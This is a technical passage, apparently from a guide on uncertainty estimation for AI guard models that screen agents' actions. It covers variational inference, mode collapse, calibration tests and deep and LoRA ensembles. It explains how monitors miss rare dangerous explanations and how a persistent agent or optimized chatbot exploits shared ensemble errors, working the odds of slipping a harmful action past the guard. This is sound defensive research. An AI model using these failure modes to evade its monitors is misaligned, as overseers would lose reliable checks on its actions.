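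The last term is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which is never negative. The term before it is therefore at most $\log P(D)$, the log of the evidence, and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Since $\log P(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, any change in $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing the ELBO also requires only the prior times the likelihood, not the intractable sum over all hypotheses.

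For the folder in the clean-up example, prior times likelihood sums to 0.010 over the four explanations, so the log evidence is −4.605. The ELBO equals this value if $q$ equals the posterior. If $q$ gives the link to the backups zero probability and divides its 5% among the other explanations in proportion to their posterior probabilities, the ELBO is −4.656.

The inference network outputs $q$. If $q$ is Gaussian, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and a sample is the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise. The sample then changes smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can use low-noise gradient estimates. Explanations made of words or arrows are discrete, so training has to rely on noisier estimates.

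### Simple families, imperfect networks and ignored explanations

A family of distributions can be too simple to match the posterior. For example, a single Gaussian can't represent two separate modes. The approximation gap is the divergence that remains even with the best member of the family. The inference network may also output a worse member than an optimizer would find by fitting each case separately, and this extra divergence is called the amortization gap.

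Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which combine an inference network with a decoder that reconstructs the data from the hidden variables, and train the two together. They trained one set of models with a simple Gaussian family and another with a more flexible family. Then they optimized the approximation separately for each of up to 1,000 training images and compared the results with the inference network's output. The gaps below are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

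| Images | Simple: approximation | Simple: amortization | Flexible: approximation | Flexible: amortization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR (photographs, simplified) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family removed most of the approximation gap, but the amortization gap remained large. A larger inference network reduced the simple family's amortization gap on clothing only from 4.22 to 3.09. A guard could use extra computation to optimize $q$ for a single high-stakes action. This would shrink the amortization gap, but it wouldn't necessarily recover a lost mode, because the objective stays the same.

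Sometimes the network lacks the information it needs. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) proves that for some models no inference network can close the amortization gap, however expressive it is. A larger network would also not fix a simpler version of the problem, in which the network receives only one folder's listing but the posterior also depends on how the company set up its other folders.

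Posterior collapse is a different failure, in which the approximate posterior equals the prior whatever the data are. The ELBO can also be written as

$$\mathbb E_q[\log P(D\mid h)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(h\mid D)\,\|\,P(h)\big).$$

If the decoder is a language model that can predict the file listing from the rest of the context without the explanation, setting $q$ to the prior reduces the KL term to zero without worsening the fit. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) notes that collapse is a particular problem with expressive decoders, so guards built on language models may be prone to it.

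With a prior of 0.25 on each explanation, a collapsed guard would give every folder a harm probability of 0.24 and block every clean-up command. If the prior for a link were 0.01 and the other three explanations split the rest equally, the guard would give every folder a harm probability of 0.03 and allow every command, even when the listing clearly showed a link.

According to *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023), collapse occurs if and only if the hidden variables are non-identifiable, meaning that different values predict the same data. The exact posterior then also equals the prior, so a better sampler can't prevent collapse. A developer can avoid it by choosing a fixed likelihood under which the explanations predict different listings, instead of training the likelihood along with the network.

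*λ-VAE* (2026) lists changing the weight on the KL term among the standard remedies for collapse, but this also changes the distribution that $q$ is trained to match. With half the usual weight, the optimal $q$ is proportional to the prior times the square of the likelihood, which shrinks the link's share as much as squaring a GFlowNet's rewards does. This would fix the collapse but make the guard overconfident.

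### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. Maximizing the ELBO minimizes reverse KL, which averages over draws from the approximation, while forward KL averages over draws from the posterior $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{q}{P}\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_P\left[\log\frac{P}{q}\right].$$

Suppose the posterior $P$ has two separate modes with weights 0.95 and 0.05, and the approximation $q$ matches the shape of the larger mode exactly but gives the smaller one no probability. Then $q/P=1/0.95$ everywhere in the larger mode, so reverse KL is $\log(1/0.95)\approx 0.051$ nats. Forward KL is infinite, because 5% of draws from the posterior land where $q$ is zero.

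In general, leaving out a mode of weight $w$ adds $-\log(1-w)$ nats to the reverse KL, or about $w$ when $w$ is small. This penalty depends only on how probable the mode is, not on how dangerous it is. Yet losing the link changes the guard's verdict on the clean-up command. The 0.051 nats are also small compared with ordinary errors. Even on handwritten digits, the amortization gap that Cremer and colleagues measured was 26 times as large.

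If the family can represent both modes, reverse KL still reaches its minimum only at the exact posterior. But *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) shows that training can lose modes even then. The approximation gets no signal from regions it never samples. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proves that when two modes are far enough apart, an approximation that treats all variables as independent can put most of its probability near one of them, depending on the modes' relative position.

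Annealing can help prevent mode collapse by starting training with a flattened version of the posterior and sharpening it gradually. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) derives a formula for the probability of losing a mode, given the starting temperature and the speed of sharpening. A suitable schedule reliably prevents this loss on mixtures of Gaussians, where the researchers know the modes. A guard's developer would have to choose the schedule without knowing how far away the dangerous explanations are.

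Forward KL covers every mode, but a simple family can still give a mode the wrong weight. Suppose the posterior has two Gaussian modes with standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 with 95% of the probability and one centred at 10 with 5%. The single Gaussian with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the posterior, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 2.4. It gives a probability of less than 0.001 to values above 8, where about 5% of the posterior lies. It also puts a lot of probability between the modes, where the posterior has almost none.

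### What forward-KL training needs

Forward KL seems to require samples from the posterior, which are the very thing the developer lacks. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, explain the standard way around this. Averaged over datasets that the model itself generates, minimizing forward KL is the same as minimizing

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim P(h)}\;\mathbb E_{D\sim P(D\mid h)}\left[-\log q(h\mid D)\right].$$

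As in the sleep phase of GFlowNet-EM, the network learns to recover hypotheses from data simulated under them. If 5% of the simulated folders with a certain listing are links, the best answer for that listing is a probability of 0.05. This method needs a simulator but no formula for the likelihood.

Reverse KL needs the formula but no simulator, and the network can train on real data even if the assumed likelihood is wrong. Mittal and colleagues found that reverse KL generally gave better predictions than forward KL. They tested both on a two-input classification problem where each hypothesis was a set of weights for a small neural network. With the same architecture and a flexible variational family, predictions were 93.6% accurate with reverse KL and 77.3% with forward KL.

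A likely reason is that many weight settings compute the same function. An approximation that tries to cover them all may put probability between them, on networks that fit the data badly, whereas one good mode is enough for accurate predictions. Fitting a single mode doesn't have this advantage for explanations of a folder, because a missed mode there is a different state of the world.

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat a chain of reasoning as the hidden variable between a question and its answer, and train the approximate posterior with forward KL to prevent collapse. The language model serves as the simulator by writing several chains without access to the answer. Each chain gets a weight based on how often it leads to a correct answer, and the approximate posterior learns to imitate the weighted chains.

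A rare explanation still has to appear in one of the chains. If the model mentions a link once in a thousand chains, a batch of eight will contain it less than 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report better results on mathematics, coding and science questions, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the chains appear with the right probabilities. For neural samplers more generally, *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) approximates a forward-KL objective by reweighting the sampler's earlier draws.

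### The relation to GFlowNets

A GFlowNet also trains a network to approximate a distribution known only up to a constant. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, prove exactly where the two methods coincide. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the forward policy $P_F$, and let $P_B(\tau)$ be the target probability of a trajectory, obtained by drawing a finished object in proportion to its reward and taking it apart with the backward policy. Then

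$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_F\,\|\,P_B)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_F}\left[\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L(\tau)\right],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the trajectory balance loss.

To prove this, we differentiate the loss. The loss is the square of a log ratio, so half its gradient is that log ratio times the gradient of $\log P_F(\tau)$. The expectation of this product is the gradient of reverse KL. The estimate of the total reward, $Z$, adds only a constant to the log ratio. Its contribution to the gradient averages to zero because the trajectory probabilities sum to one, but $Z$ makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

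The equality between the trajectory balance and reverse-KL gradients holds only for the forward policy, and only on average over its own trajectories. If the backward policy also learns from those trajectories, its two gradients generally differ. Because the forward policy's gradients match on average, on-policy GFlowNet training of that policy tends to lose modes, as maximizing the ELBO does.

The equivalence does not hold when training is off-policy. Suppose an explanation requires five yes-or-no choices to all be yes, and the current policy gives each yes a probability of 0.01. A training policy that gives each yes a probability of 0.5 samples this explanation once in 32 draws on average. To estimate the reverse-KL gradient, a variational method must weight each draw by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the training policy. For this explanation the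 ratio is $0.02^5$, or about three billionths, so the draw has almost no effect on the update. Trajectory balance uses the draw at full weight, because its loss should be zero on every trajectory.

Whitammer and colleagues tested this with datasets of 100 observations, on causal graphs small enough to compute the exact posterior. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats.

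| Training method | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy trajectory balance | 0.0000004 | 0.0005 |
| On-policy trajectory balance | 0.022 | 0.277 |
| On-policy reverse KL | 0.022 | 0.306 |
| Off-policy reverse KL | 0.014 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods performed almost equally, as the theorem predicts. With five variables, off-policy trajectory balance was still close to exact, while off-policy reverse KL was near the maximum possible error. This is strong evidence for off-policy GFlowNet training when a developer has a reward but no simulator. But five variables allow so few graphs that random exploration easily finds a good share of them, so we can infer little from this result about explanations written in sentences.

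### Overconfidence where the truth is known

In physics and biology, researchers often have a simulator but no formula for the likelihood. They train networks on simulated data to infer the simulator's parameters, and they can check the results because they know which parameters produced each dataset. Simulation-based inference, as this field is called, therefore provides the best available evidence on how reliable amortized posteriors are.

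In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms on seven problems, including epidemics, colliding black holes and streams of stars. They trained on 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each amortized method, they then simulated at least 5,000 new datasets and measured coverage, which is how often a credible region contained the true setting. A 90% region is overconfident if it contains the truth less than 90% of the time.

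Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem, including neural posterior estimation, which trains with forward KL. Small simulation budgets made this worse, but large ones didn't guarantee good coverage. Forward KL's tendency to cover every mode therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence when the network has too few simulations to learn from. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though some of these averages were still overconfident.

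The problems had at most three unknowns, far fewer than a guard would face. Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse behaviour with more unknowns, but this isn't inevitable. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) describes a network that infers 16 properties of a pair of stars, each with coverage close to the stated level. Those tests used the same simulator that generated the training data.

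An amortized posterior can quickly become less reliable outside its training range. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) reports that a network's 90% intervals contained the truth 87.5% of the time on tasks like those in training, 74% on tasks with more dimensions than any in training, and 57% on much larger datasets. Coverage fell on the larger datasets because they were unlike those in training, even though more data should make a posterior more accurate. A guard's posterior could become less reliable in the same way on an unusual server.

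### Sets that cover every possible truth

Good average coverage isn't enough for a guard. The three harmless explanations of the folder have a combined posterior probability of exactly 0.95, so they form a valid 95% credible set. This set contains the true explanation for 95% of folders with this listing, but never when the folder is a link.

*Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) presents the Frequentist-Bayes protocol, which turns any learned posterior into a set of hypotheses meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The protocol uses a separate set of calibration cases with known truths to estimate how each hypothesis's posterior score varies across the cases where that hypothesis is true. In a new case, each hypothesis gets a p-value, which is the estimated share of those cases with an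 equal or lower score. The 90% set keeps every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.10. The protocol then uses held-out cases to check, separately for each hypothesis, whether the set includes it in 90% of the cases where it is true.

Suppose a company has 99 calibration folders that it knows are links to backups, and the tenth-lowest posterior score for "link" among them is 0.004. If the guard keeps "link" in its set whenever the score is at least 0.004, it will miss about one link in ten. The folder in the example scores 0.05, so "link" stays in the set. The highest harm probability in the set is then 0.90, and the guard blocks the command. However, many harmless folders will also score above 0.004.

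In one test, Carzon and colleagues trained a network on simulated gamma rays from the Crab Nebula and used it to infer their energy and direction. Its ordinary 90% sets contained the true values 86% of the time for the Crab Nebula, 81% for a different known source and 73% for a hypothetical dark matter signal. In another test, a network trained mostly on giant stars produced 90% sets that almost never contained the true properties of stars like the Sun. The protocol brought coverage close to 90% in both tests and produced larger sets where the training data were sparse.

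The calibration cases may contain the true hypotheses in different proportions from the real cases, so they can include more of the dangerous cases that are rare in ordinary records. But a given hypothesis must produce data in the same way in both. An attacker who disguises a link as a folder of temporary files breaks this condition. The protocol returns a set of hypotheses without probabilities, so it suits a rule based on the most alarming hypothesis in the set but can't provide an average over hypotheses.

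*Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) instead combines an amortized posterior with conformal risk control, the method that sets the blocking threshold in *CORA*. Its guarantee covers the simulator's predictions, which are more relevant to a guard than the simulator's hidden settings are.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a network's posterior samples are right on average. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give the procedure:

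1. Draw a true hypothesis from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Give the data to the network and draw $L$ samples from its posterior.
4. Choose a number that can be computed for any hypothesis, such as its harm probability, and count how many of the $L$ samples have a lower value than the truth. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is exact, the truth and the $L$ samples come from the same distribution once the data are fixed, so all $L+1$ ranks of the truth among the samples should be equally common. A U-shaped histogram means the posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. Ranks can be tied because several explanations may have the same harm probability. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues,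 2022) shows that breaking such ties at random keeps the test valid.

For listings like the folder's, with 19 samples each, every rank should occur 5% of the time. If the network never proposes a link, the truth has the top rank whenever the folder is a link, and the top rank occurs 9.75% of the time, which is easy to detect. But if only one simulated listing in a hundred is like the folder's, the top rank occurs 5.05% of the time overall, and distinguishing this from 5% takes roughly 840,000 simulations.

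*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) simulates from the posterior instead of the prior, which focuses the test on the observed data and avoids simulating irrelevant cases. But if the network under test supplies that posterior, the simulations will never include a link that the network never proposes.

A collapsed network that always returns the prior can pass the original test, because the truth and the samples both come from the prior and the ranks are uniform. Modrák and colleagues detect this collapse by also ranking hypotheses by the likelihood they give to the simulated data. True hypotheses tend to fit their own data better than random draws from the prior do, so their ranks cluster at the high end when the network has collapsed.

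None of these versions can detect a difference between the simulator and the real world. A guard also rarely has an adequate simulator, because the simulator would have to produce realistic servers, users, agents and attackers for every explanation in the prior. An astronomer, by contrast, can write down how two stars produce a light curve. Simulation is partly feasible for clean-up commands, because engineers can build test servers with and without links. But for a chemistry question whose danger depends on the user's intentions, the simulator would have to imitate people with those intentions.

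A language model could write such cases, but a uniform histogram would then show only that the network correctly infers which explanation the language model used, not that real attackers write the same way. Forward-KL training has the same limitation, since it would also learn from the language model's simulated attackers.

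## Train a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble requires only several ordinary training runs, with no inference network or simulator. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks, and it became the baseline for later methods.

### The procedure

1. Start each network from different random weights.
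2. Train each one on all the data, in a different random order, with a loss that is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The usual log loss has this property.
3. For a new action, run every member and average the probabilities with equal weights.
4. Measure how much the members disagree.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, and it made performance worse. A resample the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct records. If a guard's training data held a single folder with a link to backups, about 37% of the members would train without that example.

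They recommend five members. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. Five members are enough for most of the gain in accuracy, but too few to reliably include a rare kind of network. If one training run in twenty produced a network that recognizes a certain danger, 77% of five-member ensembles would contain no such network.

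The ensemble should average its members' probabilities, not their logits. Suppose five members give the clean-up command harm scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.132, so a guard with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the command. Averaging the five logits and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.035, so the guard allows the command.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with harm probability $p$ is

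$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

It is zero when the prediction is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats at $p=0.5$. For $M$ members with scores $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and mean $\bar p$, the entropy of the mean splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+I.$$

The first part is the expected entropy, the average of the members' individual uncertainties. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It is how much learning which member is right would reduce the uncertainty about harm, on average, and it is zero if all members agree.

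For the five scores above, the total entropy is 0.390 nats. The members' individual entropies are 0.056, 0.056, 0.098, 0.098 and 0.673, which average 0.196. The mutual information is the difference, 0.194, so about half of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between members. Five members that all gave 0.132 would have the same mean and total entropy, but zero mutual information.

A guard should use the members' individual scores as well as mutual information, which is a poor alarm by itself. Scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.40 give the same 0.194, although nearly every member now assigns a high probability to harm. Mutual information is also small when the probabilities are small. If four members give 0.001 and the fifth gives 0.10, the fifth's estimate is a hundred times higher, yet the mutual information is only 0.03.

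### Different modes, arbitrary weights

A network's loss is low in many regions of weight space. Training mostly moves toward lower loss, so runs that start from different weights or see the data in a different order can end in different regions. This gives ensembles an advantage over methods that explore only the area around a single solution. However, some of these regions contain the same function with its hidden units reordered, so networks with very different weights can still make the same predictions.

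The share of training runs that end in a valley depends on how many starting points lead there, while the valley's posterior probability depends on how well its networks fit the data, how probable they are under the prior, and how wide the valley is. Suppose a predictor has one weight, training starts it at a uniformly random value between 0 and 10, and a ridge at 2 separates two equally wide valleys. Then 20% of runs end in the left valley. But if the log of prior times likelihood is 3 nats higher throughout the left valley than in the right one, the left valley's posterior probability is 95%.

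Reweighting the members by prior times likelihood would not fix this, because it ignores the width of the valleys. It would also remove most of the diversity, because with 10,000 training records, a difference of 0.001 nats in average loss gives one member 22,000 times the weight of another.

*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) interprets an ensemble as a variational posterior made of several narrow peaks. The variational loss then reduces to a sum of ordinary training losses, one per member, plus a penalty on large weight changes, with no term that rewards differences between members.

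Equal weights can still be an advantage. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that Bayesian averaging is meant to identify the one correct hypothesis, while an ensemble combines hypotheses that may all be wrong. In the earlier example, the guard's only hypotheses were loss rates of 1% and 10%, and its posterior settled on 1% although the overall rate was 3%. An equal average gives 5.5%, which is too high, but overestimating the loss rate is safer than underestimating it. Weights of 7/9 and 2/9 would give exactly 3%, which neither hypothesis can give alone.

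### Tests on shifted data

In the original experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose on the letters, and rose further as they added members. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of one trained network to get varied predictions, still assigned high confidence to some letters.

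In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five intensities, gave text classifiers messages from unfamiliar newsgroups, and scrambled the categories in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements. Ten-member ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did not match the ensembles on heavily distorted photographs, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the result.

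Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that takes little compute, divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary test images, but its calibration deteriorated sharply as distortion increased. The calibration of ensembles also deteriorated, but more slowly. Variational inference did better than ensembles on distorted digits, and dropout had lower squared error once more than 60% of the advertisement categories were scrambled.

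These tests compare predictions with outcomes. To compare an ensemble with the posterior, researchers use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that follows the gradient of the posterior to make long moves. The longer it runs, the closer its samples get to the exact posterior. According to *Looking at the posterior* (2022), researchers have run HMC on networks as large as a 20-layer image classifier, but only with intensive computation.

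*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports such a comparison. The ensembles' predictions differed noticeably from those of HMC, but less than the predictions of standard variational inference did. HMC predicted better than ensembles on ordinary test images but worse on corrupted ones, probably because corruptions activate inputs that never varied in training, and the weights on those inputs still follow the prior, as in the link example. A better approximation to a posterior over weights can therefore give worse predictions when the inputs change. An ensemble can be useful to a guard even where it samples the posterior poorly, but its good predictions aren't evidence that it has found every plausible hypothesis.

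### LoRA ensembles of language models

A language model with 13 billion weights takes up 25 GB, so an ensemble of five needs 125 GB. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, instead keep one frozen model and train five LoRA adapters of about 30 MB each. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to some of the model's weight matrices. Each member's $A$ starts random and its $B$ starts at zero, so all members initially compute the same function. They diverge because the first updates to $B$ depend on $A$, and because each run sees the data in a different order. In an ablation on one dataset, either source of randomness alone produced a useful ensemble, and data order contributed more.

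Wang and colleagues tested five-member ensembles of LLaMA-13b on multiple-choice questions. This format resembles a guard's task, which also involves choosing among a few label tokens. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of answers with similar confidence. Log loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

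| Questions | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Elementary science, with reference facts | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| School science, easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| School science, hard | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| Social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 2.72 |
| Science and mathematics | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 4.04 |

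Ensembling usually improved both accuracy and calibration over a single adapter, but on the last three sets in the table, the ensemble's log loss was worse than the 1.39 obtained by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. These sets had the fewest training examples, so the same could happen with a guard's rarest cases. A very strong weight decay on $B$ prevented the high losses but often reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding members did not prevent them. Two other remedies, stopping early and penalizing departures from the original model, could make the members so similar that ensembling no longer helped.

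*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared adapter ensembles with ensembles of fully fine-tuned networks, mostly on images. All members started from the same pretrained network. The table gives the ECE for a single network and for an ensemble of sixteen.

| Training method | Everyday objects, 1 | Everyday objects, 16 | Skin lesions, 1 | Skin lesions, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
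| Full fine-tuning | 0.145 | 0.100 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| LoRA | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.037 |

On the everyday objects, one adapter was better calibrated than an ensemble of sixteen full networks, and adding fifteen more adapters made calibration worse. Averaging predictions makes confidence less extreme, while the combined answer is right more often. This helps when the members are overconfident, but it can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. Mühlematter and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling. A developer should calibrate the finished ensemble, because calibrating each member first doesn't guarantee a calibrated average.

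The fully fine-tuned members stayed close to their common starting weights, and their predictions disagreed less than the adapters' did. This probably made them less useful as checks on one another. In a test that included street-number photographs, which none of the networks had trained on, sixteen full networks were no better than one at distinguishing those photographs from images like their training data.

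With sixteen members, the adapter ensemble used about one ninth as much memory at run time as an ensemble of full networks and was more than five times as fast on single inputs. Each member still needs its own pass through the model, so a guard with five adapters does roughly five times the computation of a guard with one. Running the other four only on doubtful cases would reduce this, but it would miss actions that the first adapter wrongly classifies as safe. On a small sentiment task, the adapter ensemble had better accuracy and log loss than a Laplace approximation over one adapter, but slightly worse ECE.

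Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters for Mistral-7b on each of three question sets and measured their disagreement by the mutual information of their answers, grouping all tokens that weren't valid options into one extra category. For the ensemble trained on science and mathematics, mutual information was more often higher on new questions from that set than on questions from the other two, so a developer using it to detect unfamiliar inputs would have tended to flag the familiar subject instead.

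In another test, many wrong answers to science questions combined high entropy with low mutual information, because each member spread its probability over the options in a similar way. The standard formula counts this as aleatoric uncertainty. Balabanov and Linander give the example of asking for the square root of 123456789, which has a definite answer that every member may be unable to compute. Likewise, if no member of a guard can work out what a shell script does, they may all give it a score of 0.05. Their agreement would then suggest that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, even though running the script in a sandbox would resolve it.

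### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) observed that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models, and sometimes when there was little training data. Epistemic uncertainty should be highest when data is scarce. It should also rise, or at least not vanish, as a network gains weights, because the network can then fit the same data in more ways.

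Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation that starts from a simple fact about averages. Suppose each member of an ensemble is itself the average of $K$ networks. As $K$ grows, every member approaches the same overall average, so the members stop disagreeing. The networks inside each member still disagree as much as before, but comparing the members' outputs no longer reveals it. In terms of variance,

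$$\text{variance between members}=\frac{\text{variance between single networks}}{K}.$$

Suppose one small network in twenty gives the clean-up command a harm score of 0.60, and the others give 0.01. The mean is 0.04. An ensemble of twenty small networks has a 64% chance of including at least one that gives 0.60. If each member is instead an average of a thousand small networks, practically all members give a score between 0.03 and 0.05, and the high score that served as a warning disappears. This collapse doesn't affect a rule based on the average harm probability, which stays the same, but it removes the information used by a rule based on the highest score or the amount of disagreement.

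Kirsch showed this by grouping 24 image classifiers in different ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on unfamiliar images shrank and became worse at detecting them. Ensembles of random forests behaved the same way in a small regression problem, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

The argument is less certain for ordinary large networks. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already acts as an ensemble because it averages over many internal sub-networks. To test for the collapse, Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of simple networks on handwritten digits, varying the network width between ensembles, and then showed them pictures of clothing. The gap below is the mean mutual information on clothing minus that on digits. The detection score is the probability that a random clothing picture has higher mutual information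 than a random digit.

| Width | Gap (nats) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.169 | 0.840 |
| ×8 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The gap nearly halved while accuracy stayed about the same, yet the detection score rose slightly. Mutual information still ranked the images well, but its values fell in a narrower range. A guard developer who reused a smaller model's alarm threshold would then miss many unfamiliar inputs. The ranking can also get worse. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found significantly worse detection in similar networks trained on photographs.

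If the hypothesis is right, the hidden disagreement should be recoverable. Kirsch took one wide digit classifier and trained ten masks, each selecting a different subset of its weights that still classified digits well. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. However, the entropy of their averaged predictions was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network. In large image models, Kirsch split the final averaging step by image region. The resulting uncertainty was better at identifying images the model got wrong, but calibration error increased.

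These extractions fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. Training the masks to differ may create disagreement that had no role in the original network. Kirsch also draws a speculative link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training from any initialization leads to the same function. This is exactly true only if the networks' initial outputs are the same, because differences in those outputs partly survive training.

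Whatever the mechanism, the experiments show that disagreement between training runs measures how much the result depends on the random start. That disagreement can become small even when the data leave the question open. Papamarkou and colleagues cite Kirsch's paper to support their doubts about posteriors over the weights of very large models. The experiments used simple networks and image models, so the size of the effect in language models is uncertain. Until someone measures it there, a developer shouldn't take agreement among large guard models as evidence of safety.

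### Ensembles under optimization pressure

Reward models are the most similar systems that have been tested to a guard that faces a persistent agent. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, then train a chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The chatbot tends to find replies that the reward model overrates, just as a persistent agent finds a guard's errors.

In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested whether an ensemble of language reward models could pick out the comparisons on which it needed more data. It did no better than random selection. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among the members was only weakly related to actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all had started from one pretrained model.

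A year later, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues used ensembles to make the target more cautious. One version scored each reply by the lowest reward that any member gave it, and another took the average reward and subtracted a penalty for disagreement. When the chatbot generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score, both versions almost eliminated its exploitation of errors in the reward. Under reinforcement learning they reduced this exploitation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The tests used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they couldn't detect any errors that it shared with the ensemble.

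Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues examined errors shared by ensemble members in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also came from separate pretraining runs. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, and those with separate pretraining did better. Neither eliminated exploitation, because all members made similar mistakes on some kinds of reply and the chatbot learned to produce those replies.

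Shared errors can greatly weaken an ensemble. Suppose a guard has five members and blocks an action if any of them flags it, and each member misses 10% of the versions of a dangerous action that an agent tries. If the errors are independent, all five miss the same version once in 100,000 times, and an agent that tries 100 versions has a 0.1% chance of getting one through. If the members also all miss the same 1% of versions, that chance rises to 63%, and using fifty members with the same shared errors would barely lower it.

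For a guard, the pretraining run is therefore the most valuable thing to vary, but also the most expensive. Adapters on one frozen model share all of its pretraining. A developer could instead combine guards built on different companies' models, but would have to keep several large models in memory. Those models may still have learned from much of the same web text, and if the developer fine-tunes them all on the same labels, they will all learn any systematic mistakes in those labels.

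## Fit a Laplace approximation to one trained model

A Laplace approximation turns one trained network into a posterior over predictors. The developer measures how sharply the training loss rises around the trained weights and treats the weights as uncertain in the directions where it rises slowly. This needs no second training run, so a developer can add it to a guard already in use. But it describes only the weights near one solution, and it has done less well in later comparisons than in the first ones.

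### From curvature to a Gaussian

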